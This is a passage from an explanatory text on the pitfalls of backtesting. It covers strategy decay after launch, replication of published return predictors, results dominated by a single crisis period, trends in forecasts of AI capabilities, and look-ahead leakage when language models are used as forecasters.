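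Live returns were still positive in a 2019 follow-up by Suhonen and Lennkh, which covered 349 strategies from 17 banks. LeCompte reports in *Alternative Beta Live* that the strategies earned 0.80 percent a year above cash before fees from 2008 to 2017, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.88. Those two figures imply a volatility of less than 1 percent, so the ratio presumably describes a mixture of many strategies whose gains and losses largely cancelled out. The strategies that traded shares had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.21.

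Liu's sample is the largest, with 1,726 strategies from ten institutions between 2009 and 2025, and the results point to a different kind of selection. The study compares returns in the six or twelve months before launch with those in the six or twelve months after it, with all strategies scaled to a volatility of 10 percent a year. Returns fell by 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points, or 0.2 to 0.3 in Sharpe ratio. The figures exclude trading costs, so costs can't explain the drop.

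Liu compared each strategy with the average of all the others of its type, such as other strategies that buy recent winners. After adjusting for this average, Liu found that a strategy's results before launch barely predicted its results afterwards. Most of the strong performance in backtests came from good periods for the whole type. The performance of strategies launched after the best periods for their type also declined by over four percentage points more than that of strategies launched after the worst.

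The decline seems to reflect a change in market conditions, but the banks' timing is part of the cause. If they tend to launch a type of strategy when its recent record is excellent, they are selecting a start date as well as a rule, and a return to normal conditions is enough to make the results disappoint. Competition seems to have mattered less, since the number of similar strategies launched around the same time did not by itself predict the size of the decline. But Liu used at most a year of data on each side of the launch, so the study provides little evidence of how far the banks had overfitted the rest of their backtests, which averaged almost 14 years.

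The most direct evidence on data snooping comes from Quantopian, a website where people wrote and backtested trading rules, and which logged how often each user ran a backtest. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests of 888 of these rules with at least six months of later data. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in the later one. However, even a perfect backtest would have predicted the later ratio poorly, because six months is so short. If the true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, knowing them exactly would explain only about 11 percent of the variation over six months.

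The study's other main result was that the more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest. Selection would produce this pattern, whereas a market-wide change should have hurt heavily and lightly tested rules about equally. Copying by other traders is also an unlikely cause, because the users had not published their rules.

### Do published predictors replicate?

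Some researchers think warnings about data snooping have gone too far, at least for the best-known predictors of share returns. In *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing* (2022), Chen and Zimmermann rebuilt 161 predictors that had been clearly significant in the original papers, and 98 percent were significant again. The replication rules out widespread coding errors and invented results, but it is a weak test for data snooping because a lucky pattern will reappear when someone else analyses the same years.

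Their stronger argument is that the published results are too large to come from luck alone. If every predictor were worthless and journals had printed those that passed the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, most published results would lie just above that threshold and average about 2.3. The average in McLean and Pontiff's sample is 3.55, a level that a worthless predictor reaches about once in 5,000 tries. The results also vary far more than they would by luck. From this kind of evidence, Chen and Zimmermann estimated in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2020) that selection had inflated the average published return by only about 12 percent, well below the upper limit of 26 percent.

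Other countries provide data that the original researchers mostly had not used. Liu reports that Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) tested 153 predictors in 93 countries and found that most held up outside the original samples. The strongest ones weakened after publication, but in a way that fits investors gradually learning the true size of the effect better than it fits pure data mining. Share prices in different countries tend to move together, so the 93 countries amount to far fewer than 93 independent tests. Even so, a pattern found by luck in American data has no particular reason to appear in Japan.

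The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they often answer different questions. A predictor can be real and still have an inflated backtest. An average decline of 26 percent could mean that about a quarter of the predictors were worthless and the rest were as good as reported, or that all of them were real but returned about a quarter less than reported. McLean and Pontiff reject both the view that returns vanish after publication and the view that they don't fall at all.

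The evidence for replication also comes from predictors that were more likely than most to hold up. Journals had reviewed them, many had an economic rationale, and the original samples averaged 27 years. The strategies on Quantopian and in the banks' brochures had not been screened this way, and their backtests predicted later performance much less well. A predictor that replicates may still not make money, because the returns that remain after publication are highest in the shares that are most expensive or risky to trade.

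## Historical records: results that rest on a single period

A model that outperformed its benchmark over thirty years may have done so by a little in most years or by a lot in just one. The average score can be the same in both cases, but the first record gives more reason to trust the model next year.

Let D be the sum of the loss differences over the whole test, and d their sum over one period. The period is dominant if D is positive but D − d is not. This definition is useful only for periods that are short compared with the record, since leaving out half of the data can undo almost any result.

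### Finding a dominant period

The model from the overlapping-windows example gained 1 unit a month in months 145 to 156 and lost 0.05 units in each of the other 168 test months. Four checks, in rising order of effort, would expose it:

1. Plot the running total of the loss differences. The line rises when the model does better than the benchmark and falls when it does worse. Here it slides to −4.2 by month 144, jumps to 7.8 by month 156 and slides back to 3.6.
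2. Average the loss differences within separate windows. Of the 15 test years, one averages 1 and the other 14 average −0.05.
3. Leave out each window in turn and recalculate the overall average. Without months 145 to 156 it drops from 0.02 to −0.05. Without any other year it rises to 0.025.
4. Test whether the model's advantage varied over time by more than chance would explain.

The running total is the most informative of these for the effort it takes. It gives the result for every possible start date, because the total from any month to the end of the record is the line's final height minus its height at that month. A researcher who searches for the best start date is therefore looking for the line's lowest point.

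The third check has two versions. The simpler one drops the episode from the scores but leaves it in the training data, so later forecasts still depend on it. The stricter one removes the episode from both, which shows what the researcher would have built and earned without it.

A critic can also misuse the third check, because the best year of any record supplies more than an equal share of the gain, even when a model's merit is steady. The table shows the average effect of leaving out the best of the 15 years when the 180 monthly loss differences are independent and normally distributed around a constant average. Without random variation, each year would supply 7 percent of the gain.

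| t-statistic of the full record | Share of the gain from the best year | t-statistic without that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 29% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 22% | 2.4 |

A drop from 2.0 to 1.5 is therefore not evidence of a dominant period. A weak result often depends on one year because there was little gain to begin with. The check is most informative when a result that looked strong disappears.

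Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments*, designed the fluctuation test for the fourth check. It moves a window of m months through the test period and calculates, for each position,

F = (sum of the loss differences in the window) / (σ√m)

Here σ² is the variance of the monthly loss differences, adjusted for correlation between neighbouring months. The test uses the largest value over all the windows, so when each window covers a fifth of the test period, its 5 percent threshold is about 3.2 instead of 1.96.

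In the example, a 36-month window that contains the whole good year has a sum of 10.8. If the researcher ignores the correlation between months, σ is 0.26 and F is 6.9, far above the threshold. With a Newey–West correction over 12 months, σ is 0.74 and F is only 2.4. Because the twelve gains came in a row, they count in the corrected test as closer to one event than twelve. Researchers who report this test should say how they estimated the variance, because the conclusion can depend on it.

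### American share returns and the oil shock

The best-known period to dominate results in forecasting research is the oil shock of 1973 to 1975. Oil prices roughly quadrupled, and American shares lost almost half their value by the autumn of 1974 before recovering strongly.

In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Welch and Goyal (2008) tested the variables that economists had proposed for forecasting share returns, such as dividend yields and interest rates, against the average of past returns. The models had generally forecast poorly for thirty years, both in-sample and out-of-sample. Many had looked significant in earlier studies only because of the years up to the oil shock, and especially the shock itself. Welch and Goyal plotted each model's cumulative performance against the benchmark, so readers could see this for each variable.

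The success of several predictors at the same time is not very reassuring. When share prices fall by half, every ratio with the price in its denominator rises, so the dividend yield and the earnings yield gave much the same signal in 1974, and their successes should largely be counted as one.

Hansen and Timmermann show how the test results for one of these models depend on when testing begins. The model's predictor is the default spread, the gap between the interest rates on riskier and safer corporate bonds. They used monthly returns on the S&P 500 from January 1926 to December 2010, refitted the model on an expanding window, and tried every start date for the test from July 1934 to May 2002. Every test ended in December 2010.

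The default spread model beat the benchmark with p-values consistently below 5 to 10 percent when testing began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. A researcher who started earlier or later would have found no significant advantage. Starting after the mid-1970s leaves out the oil shock, and starting before the 1950s apparently adds years in which the model did worse than the benchmark. The smallest p-value was 0.034, but it exceeds 10 percent after correction for the search over start dates, so the model's success is not significant at the usual levels.

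One episode can matter so much partly because the total gain is small. Hansen and Timmermann measure the sum of the loss differences in units of the error variance, which is the squared error of a typical month. The highest value from any start date was 2.01, so over several decades of forecasts the model saved about the squared error of two typical months.

One bad month can account for a good part of that. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, and in one month the market falls 20 points below the benchmark's forecast. A model that happened to forecast half a point less than the benchmark has a squared error of 19.5² instead of 20². The difference is 0.65 error variances, a third of the default spread's best total from any start date.

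Reporting several test periods doesn't necessarily reveal that a result rests on a single stretch of years. Hansen and Timmermann describe a study by Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2010) that used the periods 1965–2005, 1976–2005 and 2000–2005. All three include 2000–2005, and only the longest includes the oil shock. Separate periods, such as 1965–1975, 1976–1999 and 2000–2005, would show much more clearly when a model had worked.

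### The reply from Campbell and Thompson

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, answered that Welch and Goyal had tested the models in an unnecessarily naive form. A regression fitted to a short record may estimate that a high dividend yield predicts low returns, which makes little economic sense, or forecast that shares will earn less than cash. No sensible investor would act on such forecasts, so Campbell and Thompson set a coefficient to zero when it had the wrong sign and set negative forecasts of the excess return to zero. With these restrictions, many of the models beat the historical average.

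They also argued that a tiny gain in accuracy can be worth a lot. If a model explains a share R² of the variation in returns, and S is the Sharpe ratio of simply holding shares, an investor who adjusts the holding to each forecast raises the average excess return by the proportion

R²/(1 − R²) × (1 + S²)/S²

With an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4, the monthly S² is about 0.013. A monthly R² of only 0.5 percent would then raise the excess return by about 38 percent, though the investor would take more risk on average to earn it. So even a small gain of two error variances over several decades could matter to an investor if it were real and lasting.

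The restrictions are reasonable, and they work mainly by limiting the damage in periods when a model's estimates are bad. But they don't show whether the gains recur. If most of the R² comes from three years in the 1970s, so does most of the extra return. Campbell and Thompson also already knew the historical data when they chose the restrictions, although economic theory would have suggested the same ones beforehand.

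Most of the predictors have since done poorly on new data. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) repeated the exercise with data to the end of 2021, adding 29 variables that other researchers had published after the first study. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in-sample. Half of those that were still significant forecast poorly out-of-sample. A few still did reasonably well both in-sample and out-of-sample.

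The dividend yield did better than the default spread in the start-date test. According to Hansen and Timmermann, its smallest p-value was below 0.001, which remains significant after correcting for the search across start dates. The evidence was strongest at the two ends of the range, with a p-value of 0.01 when testing began in the mid-1930s and lower values for starts in the late 1990s or later. The mid-1930s result is the better evidence because it covers about 75 years. The tests with late start dates cover little more than a decade, with two very large falls in share prices, and correcting for a lucky choice of start date doesn't make up for such a short record.

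A dominant period can also make a good model look bad. In a second application, Hansen and Timmermann forecast American inflation from 1960 to 2007. The benchmark used only the previous two months of inflation, and the larger model added four factors summarising 131 economic series. With test periods that began in the early to mid-1970s, the larger model did far worse than the benchmark, by up to 23 error variances. When testing began after the Federal Reserve changed its monetary policy in 1979, the larger model looked useful, with p-values as low as about 0.02.

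Even the smallest p-value was not significant after correction. Hansen and Timmermann then discarded all data from before 1983, which removed the change of policy, and the smallest corrected p-value was still above 10 percent. The 1970s were arguably exceptional, so excluding them gave the model a fair chance, but the evidence remained weak.

### A pairs trade in the pandemic

The PepsiCo and Coca-Cola study, *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure*, has so few trades that a reader can apply the checks by hand. Its strategy trades on gaps between the two share prices, and the three walk-forward tests each started with $100,000:

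| Test year | Trades | Profit or loss | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12 | $13,794 | 2.14 |
| 2021 | 1 | −$391 | −0.07 |
| 2022 | 1 | −$2,796 | −0.50 |

Together, the three years had a respectable Sharpe ratio of 0.64 and a profit of $10,607. Without 2020, the profit becomes a loss of $3,187, so 2020 is a dominant period.

The study first chose the strategy's trading thresholds using the full five years from 2018 to 2023. It then chose them again without February to April 2020, when the arrival of COVID-19 drove prices apart before they quickly converged again. This is the strict version of the third check, because the researcher removed those months from the data used to choose the thresholds as well as from the scores. The periods before and after the gap each had their own starting capital and volatility estimates, so joining them did not create a false jump in returns.

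The search picked the same thresholds again, but the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.28 and the profit from $16,941 to $5,759. The number of trades fell only from nine to eight. Three of the sixty months, and apparently very few trades, had produced about two thirds of the profit. With five years of data, a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 is only 0.6 standard errors above zero. It was also the highest from 901 combinations of thresholds, and its Deflated Sharpe Ratio was 0.42, far below the usual requirement of 0.95.

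The pandemic probably affected the later tests as well. The thresholds for 2020 came from the calm years 2018 and 2019, and the strategy opened a trade when prices were 1.30 standard deviations from their usual relation. The training windows for 2021 and 2022 both included the pandemic, and the thresholds rose to 2.15 and 2.00. With thresholds this high, the strategy rarely trades in normal conditions. A single episode can therefore inflate the results of a rolling backtest while it is in the test window and then distort the model for as long as it stays in the training window.

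With its thresholds frozen, the strategy made one trade from 2023 onwards and lost $28,131. Coca-Cola's and PepsiCo's share prices drifted apart and had not come back together by the end of the data. Over the original estimation period, a 1 percent rise in Coca-Cola's share price was associated with a 1.66 percent rise in PepsiCo's. From 2023, the estimated relation was slightly negative. Two versions that kept updating this relation lost $27,163 and $32,752, so stale estimates alone don't explain the failure. One trade is very little evidence about the strategy's long-run value, but nothing in the later data supports the backtest.

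### Should a crisis count?

When a crisis dominates the results, one response is to exclude it and judge the model on the remaining months. One reason to do this is that a model can be right about a crisis by accident. If a predictor happened to be low in 1973 for reasons unconnected with oil, the model is credited with a whole run of correct months for what was one correct call. Another reason is that most future forecasts will be for ordinary months, and a different model may be best in those.

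The case against excluding crises is that some models are designed for them. The default spread widens when investors fear bankruptcies, so someone who believes in it as a predictor would expect it to predict little in calm decades and a lot in a slump. Excluding slumps removes the only months in which the theory makes a strong prediction. Errors in a crisis are also the most expensive, so a user who cares about losses can't drop them from the average.

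Excluding crisis months also biases results in the model's favor if researchers choose the months after seeing the results. A researcher may well call March 2020 unrepresentative if the model lost money that month, but keep it as a stress test if the model made money. It would be fairer to define a crisis in advance by a measure other than the model's score, such as market volatility above a stated level, and to report every model with and without the crisis months.

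Much of the disagreement is about how often crises occur. The model with one good year gained 12 units in that year and lost 0.6 units in each of the others. It is worth using if such a year comes at least once in 21 years, and the record contains one in 15 years. If we treat each year as an independent draw, a 95 percent confidence interval for the frequency runs from about once in 600 years to about once in three. The model could therefore be excellent or useless, and anyone who wants to use it needs a reason from outside the backtest to expect more such years.

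If the model made many separate forecasts during the crisis, on different assets and in both directions, and most were right, its success is less likely to be luck than if it held one position throughout. The evidence is also stronger if the predictor moved for the reason the theory gives. Neither observation shows how often crises will occur, but both help in judging whether the model would work in the next one.

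### Why more windows can't supply a second crisis

Running more tests on the same historical record does not stop a result from depending on one crisis. Shorter steps, overlapping windows and recombined blocks all produce more scores, but overlapping windows count the same episode again. If the record contains only one oil shock, no rearrangement of it will show how the model does in a second. Making more forecasts within the same period has the same limit, because a single event, such as an election, can decide many of them at once.

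Other countries can help, but less than their number suggests. Suppose a researcher tests a model in 20 countries, and the scores are equally noisy with a correlation of r between every pair. Their average is as precise as one from

20 / (1 + 19r)

independent countries. With a correlation of 0.6 that is 1.6 countries, and even an unlimited number of countries would be worth no more than 1/0.6, or 1.7. The oil shock hit most industrial economies within months, so for that episode the correlation is likely to be high.

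Records from other countries are much more informative when those countries have had crises of their own. Share prices in Japan collapsed from 1990, the Nordic countries had banking crises in the early 1990s, and several Asian economies had a currency crisis in 1997. Each of these can serve as a fairly new test of a model of how shares behave in a slump. For the same reason, other markets, such as corporate bonds or commodities, help most when their bad periods come at different times. Shares may behave differently in different countries, so a failure in Thailand doesn't prove that a model was wrong about the United States.

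Longer records add real crises too, but from a time when banks, laws and data were different. They can also contain their own dominant period. The evidence for mean reversion in share returns, for example, came from 1926 to 1946, so the longer record had created the result instead of diluting it. With the default spread, going back further weakened the evidence. In both cases the longer record was useful because it showed where the result came from, which a researcher who reported only the average would have missed.

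### Forecasts of AI progress

This problem is more severe for forecasts of AI progress. The relevant record is only a few years long and includes at least one large change, the arrival in late 2024 of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six ways of forecasting language models' scores on standard tests, known as benchmarks. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of roughly equal size and ran a walk-forward test with an expanding window, which gave three test windows. For the leading models, the typical error ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on the method.

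The most accurate method predicted a general measure of a model's ability from its release date, then predicted the benchmark score from that measure. Its error was 8.2 points. A similar method, which measured ability by how often people preferred a model's answers, had an error of 9.5 points. Pimpale and colleagues chose the second method for their forecasts because its data were available for almost all leading models. With three test windows, the gap of 1.3 points is no reason to object to that choice.

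The length of the windows is a bigger weakness. Some covered only two months, while the forecasts looked about a year ahead, to January 2026. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods. Nearly all their models also dated from before the change to reasoning models, so the backtest could not measure any error that change would add to the forecasts. They warn that progress might be faster than they forecast.

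### One trend with three speeds

The most widely used record of AI progress comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on 170 tasks, mostly in software. They then estimated each AI model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. From 2019 to early 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every 207 days.

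In Kwa and colleagues' study of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, the estimated doubling time depended on the start date. It was 172 days with models from 2023 onwards and without the very short tasks, and about three months in exploratory work with models from 2024 alone. They had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025, so they put little confidence in the faster trend. They had added the very short tasks partly to extend the record back to 2019, because a trend from two years of data was too fragile to extrapolate.

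METR (2026) later enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. The last column of the table is a simple extrapolation that extends each of the newer trends by one year, starting from the 320-minute time horizon METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | Time horizon after one more year |
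|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 92 hours |

For models from before 2023, the enlarged set reuses the original measurements, so the two figures in the first row are nearly the same. The three forecasts for a single year ahead differ by a factor of almost five, even though they come from the same kind of measurement. Choosing between them means choosing a start date, as it did for the default spread.

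Uncertainty in the measurements affects the trend much less than the choice of start date does. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times, including failed attempts. The time horizons shifted considerably, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half.

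The time-horizon scale may make progress look faster in some ranges than in others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with a much smaller improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By METR's measurements, the leading models passed through most of that range between early 2023 and late 2024, which could have inflated the growth rate for those years. But this can't explain the continued fast growth in 2025, when the models were already beyond 30 minutes.

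### Was the acceleration a one-off?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds a longer record by combining the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability. A forecast made in September 2024 by extending the earlier trend would have been slightly too low for the following year. Every model that set a new record after the cut-off was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose this date as close to a worst case, so the error is weak evidence of how such forecasts do in general. It does show that the miss was small in one case where a change of method arrived just after the forecaster's data ended.

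A program that searched for the point at which progress sped up selected April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times what it had been before. That was some months before the first reasoning model appeared, so reasoning may not be the whole explanation. Taken alone, the record is weak evidence of a change, because it fell just short of the factor of two that the program required, and the program also found false accelerations in 38 percent of simulated records in which progress was steady. METR's data also suggest an acceleration, but they cover many of the same models in the same months, so they are not a second, independent episode.

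A forecaster who thinks reasoning was a one-off gain would treat 2024 and 2025 as a dominant period and go back to the slower trend. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, went further and argued that progress might soon level off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's 15 leading models and found that it had already passed its steepest point in June 2025. They offered this as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, because they could check the fit only in-sample.

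Later data allow a rough check. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. The leading models of spring and summer 2025 had time horizons of about 100 minutes, so the curve implies a ceiling of around 200 minutes. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, reached 289 minutes on the same tasks. That figure has a wide uncertainty range, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, but progress continued. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that when an S-curve is fitted to the early part of a growth process, small changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings.

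The opposite view is that new methods are a normal part of AI progress, so a forecast should include the gains from them. On this view, leaving out the reasoning models would be like leaving out the slumps when testing the default spread. Earlier advances in the field also came from changes of method, which gives this view some support. But a record that starts in 2019 contains too few such changes to estimate how often they happen.

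Events in 2026 favoured the faster trends. Early in the year, a forecaster wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster had raised this to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend was the right one, but within about a month considered even that too low. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The record is therefore becoming less precise where the competing forecasts differ most.

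Some forecasters have since given even more weight to the most recent data. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to an estimate by METR that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). All of them now expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Previously, the most bullish of them had given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. If AI is speeding up its own development, as METR's estimate suggests, the forecasters are right to discount older data, but their forecast then rests on a short period at one company.

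We can't determine which forecasters to trust by scoring their past forecasts, because those scores also come from one short period. If someone scores several groups on 18 months of unusually fast progress, the forecasters inclined to expect rapid change will do well even if their method is poor. In a slower period, the more cautious forecasters would have done well instead.

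## Backtests of language models and backtests run by AI agents

A walk-forward test refits the model on each training window, but hardly anyone can afford to do this with a large language model. Researchers instead use a model already trained on text up to a cutoff date. If the cutoff is December 2023 and the backtest covers 2010 to 2020, the training text probably describes the outcomes in every test window. Rolling windows, expanding windows and purge gaps control only the data that the researcher supplies, so none of them removes this leak.

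Test dates after the model's training cutoff are clean, meaning that the training data doesn't include their outcomes, but there are few of them. With one year of clean data, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1, which is too large to distinguish a good strategy from a useless one. Switching to a newer model usually shortens the clean period.

### How the answers reach the model

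Researchers also backtest language models on questions about world events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak into these tests.

Sometimes a question's inclusion in a backtest reveals its answer. Suppose forecasters in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher puts the question into a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so only her death could have settled the question by 2025. A model that knows the year of the test can therefore answer "no" without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published data set, and at least 10 percent in another, had this flaw. They recommend keeping only questions for which the researcher could have confirmed any possible answer by the date of the test.

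Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a related fault, because the news mostly covers things that happened. In one such data set, even weak classifiers got more than 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts.

Many forecasting systems let the model search the web for pages from before the forecast date, but search engines don't apply date limits reliably. Paleka and colleagues searched for the peace group Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January to September 2024. One result mentioned the group's Nobel Prize, which the committee announced that October. The ranking of results can also leak later information. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently ranked the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. Deleting pages that mention later events wouldn't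 fix the ranking, because the highly ranked pages may be old. A simpler search program would avoid this problem but also find less.

Stated training cutoffs are also unreliable. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and answered that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly gave 15 November as the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. It may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing the meeting in October. Even if it did, developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. The model's release date is a safer limit, although developers sometimes add newer facts to the instructions included in every conversation.

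### One election can decide many questions

A test without leaks can still mislead if one event decides many of the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts American politics and economics in 2025 as if it were September 2024. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election that November.

Suppose the election is a toss-up, and each of 100 such questions has a 90 percent chance of a "yes" if the Republicans win and a 10 percent chance if the Democrats win. The table shows the expected Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better.

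| Forecast for every question | Republicans win | Democrats win | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% (assumes a Republican win) | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The overconfident model is worse on average but has an even chance of beating the calibrated one by a wide margin. If a researcher compares many models and some lean each way, those that leaned towards the eventual winner will top the ranking. Using 100 questions doesn't help, because the forecasts all depend on the same guess. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models forecast in this way, though the winner of a human forecasting contest in 2022 admitted to doing something similar on purpose.

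Their remedy is to test models on several disjoint periods, each with its own forecast date. If a model forecasts both halves of 2025 from September 2024, the same bet on the election wins or loses in both. The forecasts for the second half therefore have to be made from a date after the election, when the model is allowed to know the result. An overconfident model then needs a new lucky guess in each period. Its chance of guessing right in four periods is about 6 percent, although we would still expect one of 16 such models to manage it.

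### Testing a model's memory

Several studies have tried to measure how much leakage through the weights improves financial forecasts. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) first tested the recall of Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with a cutoff of December 2023. They gave it only a company's name and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" also allowed as an answer. The total probability the model gave to "up" and "down" measures its apparent recall.

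For example, Kodak's shares rose about 318 percent during trading on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. Given only the company's name and the date, the model put the probability of a rise at 99.99 percent. For dates in 2024, after its cutoff, it almost always answered "unknown".

Gao and colleagues then asked the same model whether each of 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 was good, neutral or bad for the company's share price. Across all headlines, a rating one step more favourable was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. The increase was 0.14 points when the model's answers indicated no memory of that day, and 0.30 points when they indicated complete certainty of remembering it. If memory explains the whole difference between these two figures, it supplied about a third of the model's average predictive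 power. Gao and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern when they used the model to forecast companies' capital spending from transcripts of calls with investors.

Memory may not explain the whole gap, however. The model reported the most memories in eventful years such as 2020, when headlines may matter more anyway. Its reported memories were also often wrong. Returns were only about half a percentage point higher when it reported being sure of a rise than when it reported being sure of a fall, while daily returns in the sample had a standard deviation of about 4 points. Gao and colleagues note that the gap was no longer significant in 2024, but by then the model reported almost no memories, so there was very little to compare. The model's judgements of headlines still predicted returns in 2024, so memory can't have been the only source of its success.

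### Comparing models from different years

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, measured the leak more directly by training twelve small language models from scratch, one on text ending in each year from 2013 to 2024. The models judged 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. In the clean test, the model from the previous year judged each headline, so the 2019 model judged those from 2020. In the leaky test, the 2024 model judged all of them. The table gives returns in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

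| | Dated models | 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| Next-day return per standard deviation of the judgement | 28.3 | 33.0 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio of a daily portfolio | 3.20 | 3.65 |

The leaky version therefore had about 17 percent more predictive power. Replacing the dated models with the 2024 model added only 4.7 basis points. Yan and colleagues emphasise a much larger figure, which they get by splitting the 2024 model's judgement into the dated model's judgement and the difference between the two. One standard deviation of this difference was associated with an extra return of 26.4 basis points.

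Some of the 26.4 basis points may not come from knowledge of the future. Two analysts who read the same headline make different mistakes, so a second opinion usually adds information even if neither analyst knows the outcome. Comparing two clean models, such as those from 2018 and 2019 on headlines from 2020, would show how large this effect is.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* and found that training on future data usually made forecasts worse. They used five models that forecast numbers from past numbers, not language models. Each model came in yearly versions and forecast returns in 14 national share markets one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They compared the last clean version of each model with the next three, whose training data ran into the year of the forecast or beyond.

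For American shares, the later versions were less accurate in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and horizon. The median loss of accuracy was about 6 percent of a simple benchmark's squared error. In the median case, using the later versions would have left an investor worse off by the equivalent of 1.8 percentage points of return a year. Retraining itself did not cause the loss, since moving to the last clean version from the one before it improved accuracy by 0.7 percent of the benchmark's error, while moving from there to the first leaky version reduced it by 5.7 percent.

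The 20 combinations are far from independent, because they use the same months and only two families of models. The result also depended on the training data. When the models were also trained on other countries' shares, the later versions were slightly more accurate for the United States in the median case. A model given only a series of returns may also be less able to recognise a date than one given the text "Kodak, July 2020". But future data still change the patterns it learns, and those patterns may fit earlier years badly. Chen and colleagues stress that a leaky forecast is invalid as a backtest even if the leak made it less accurate.

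### Subtracting the memory

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tried to remove the memory from existing models with a method called FINCAD. A language model picks each word by giving every possible word a score. FINCAD calculates the scores twice, once with the financial data in the prompt and once with a prompt that leaves out the data and pushes the model to recall what happened. It then combines them:

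adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the data − a × score from memory

The strength a increases when the model seems unusually sure about a particular share on a particular date.

Li and colleagues had five models trade the shares of Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon. The models' training data covered 2010 to 2020 and ended before 2025. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, FINCAD reduced the final value of the investments by an average of 45 percent in the first period and barely changed it in 2025. The largest average reduction for any model was 67 percent. These reductions compound over eleven years, so 45 percent corresponds to about 5 percent a year.

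Li and colleagues say that these reductions are not an exact measure of the leak. All five companies did very well in that decade, so anything that made a model less willing to hold their shares would have cut its profits. Even before the correction, Qwen2.5-14B earned less on each company than an investor who simply held the shares, so any memory it had of what would happen was not enough to beat that strategy.

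The studies disagree about both the size and the direction of the effect. In one of the two headline studies, memory supplied up to a third of the predictive power, while in the other the leak supplied about a seventh. Model size may explain the difference, since larger models tend to memorise more and Llama-3.3-70B is more than 50 times the size of the DatedGPT models. The effect also seems to vary with the task, so a researcher can't deduct a percentage found in one of these studies from the results of another backtest.

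### Dated models, anonymised inputs and live tests

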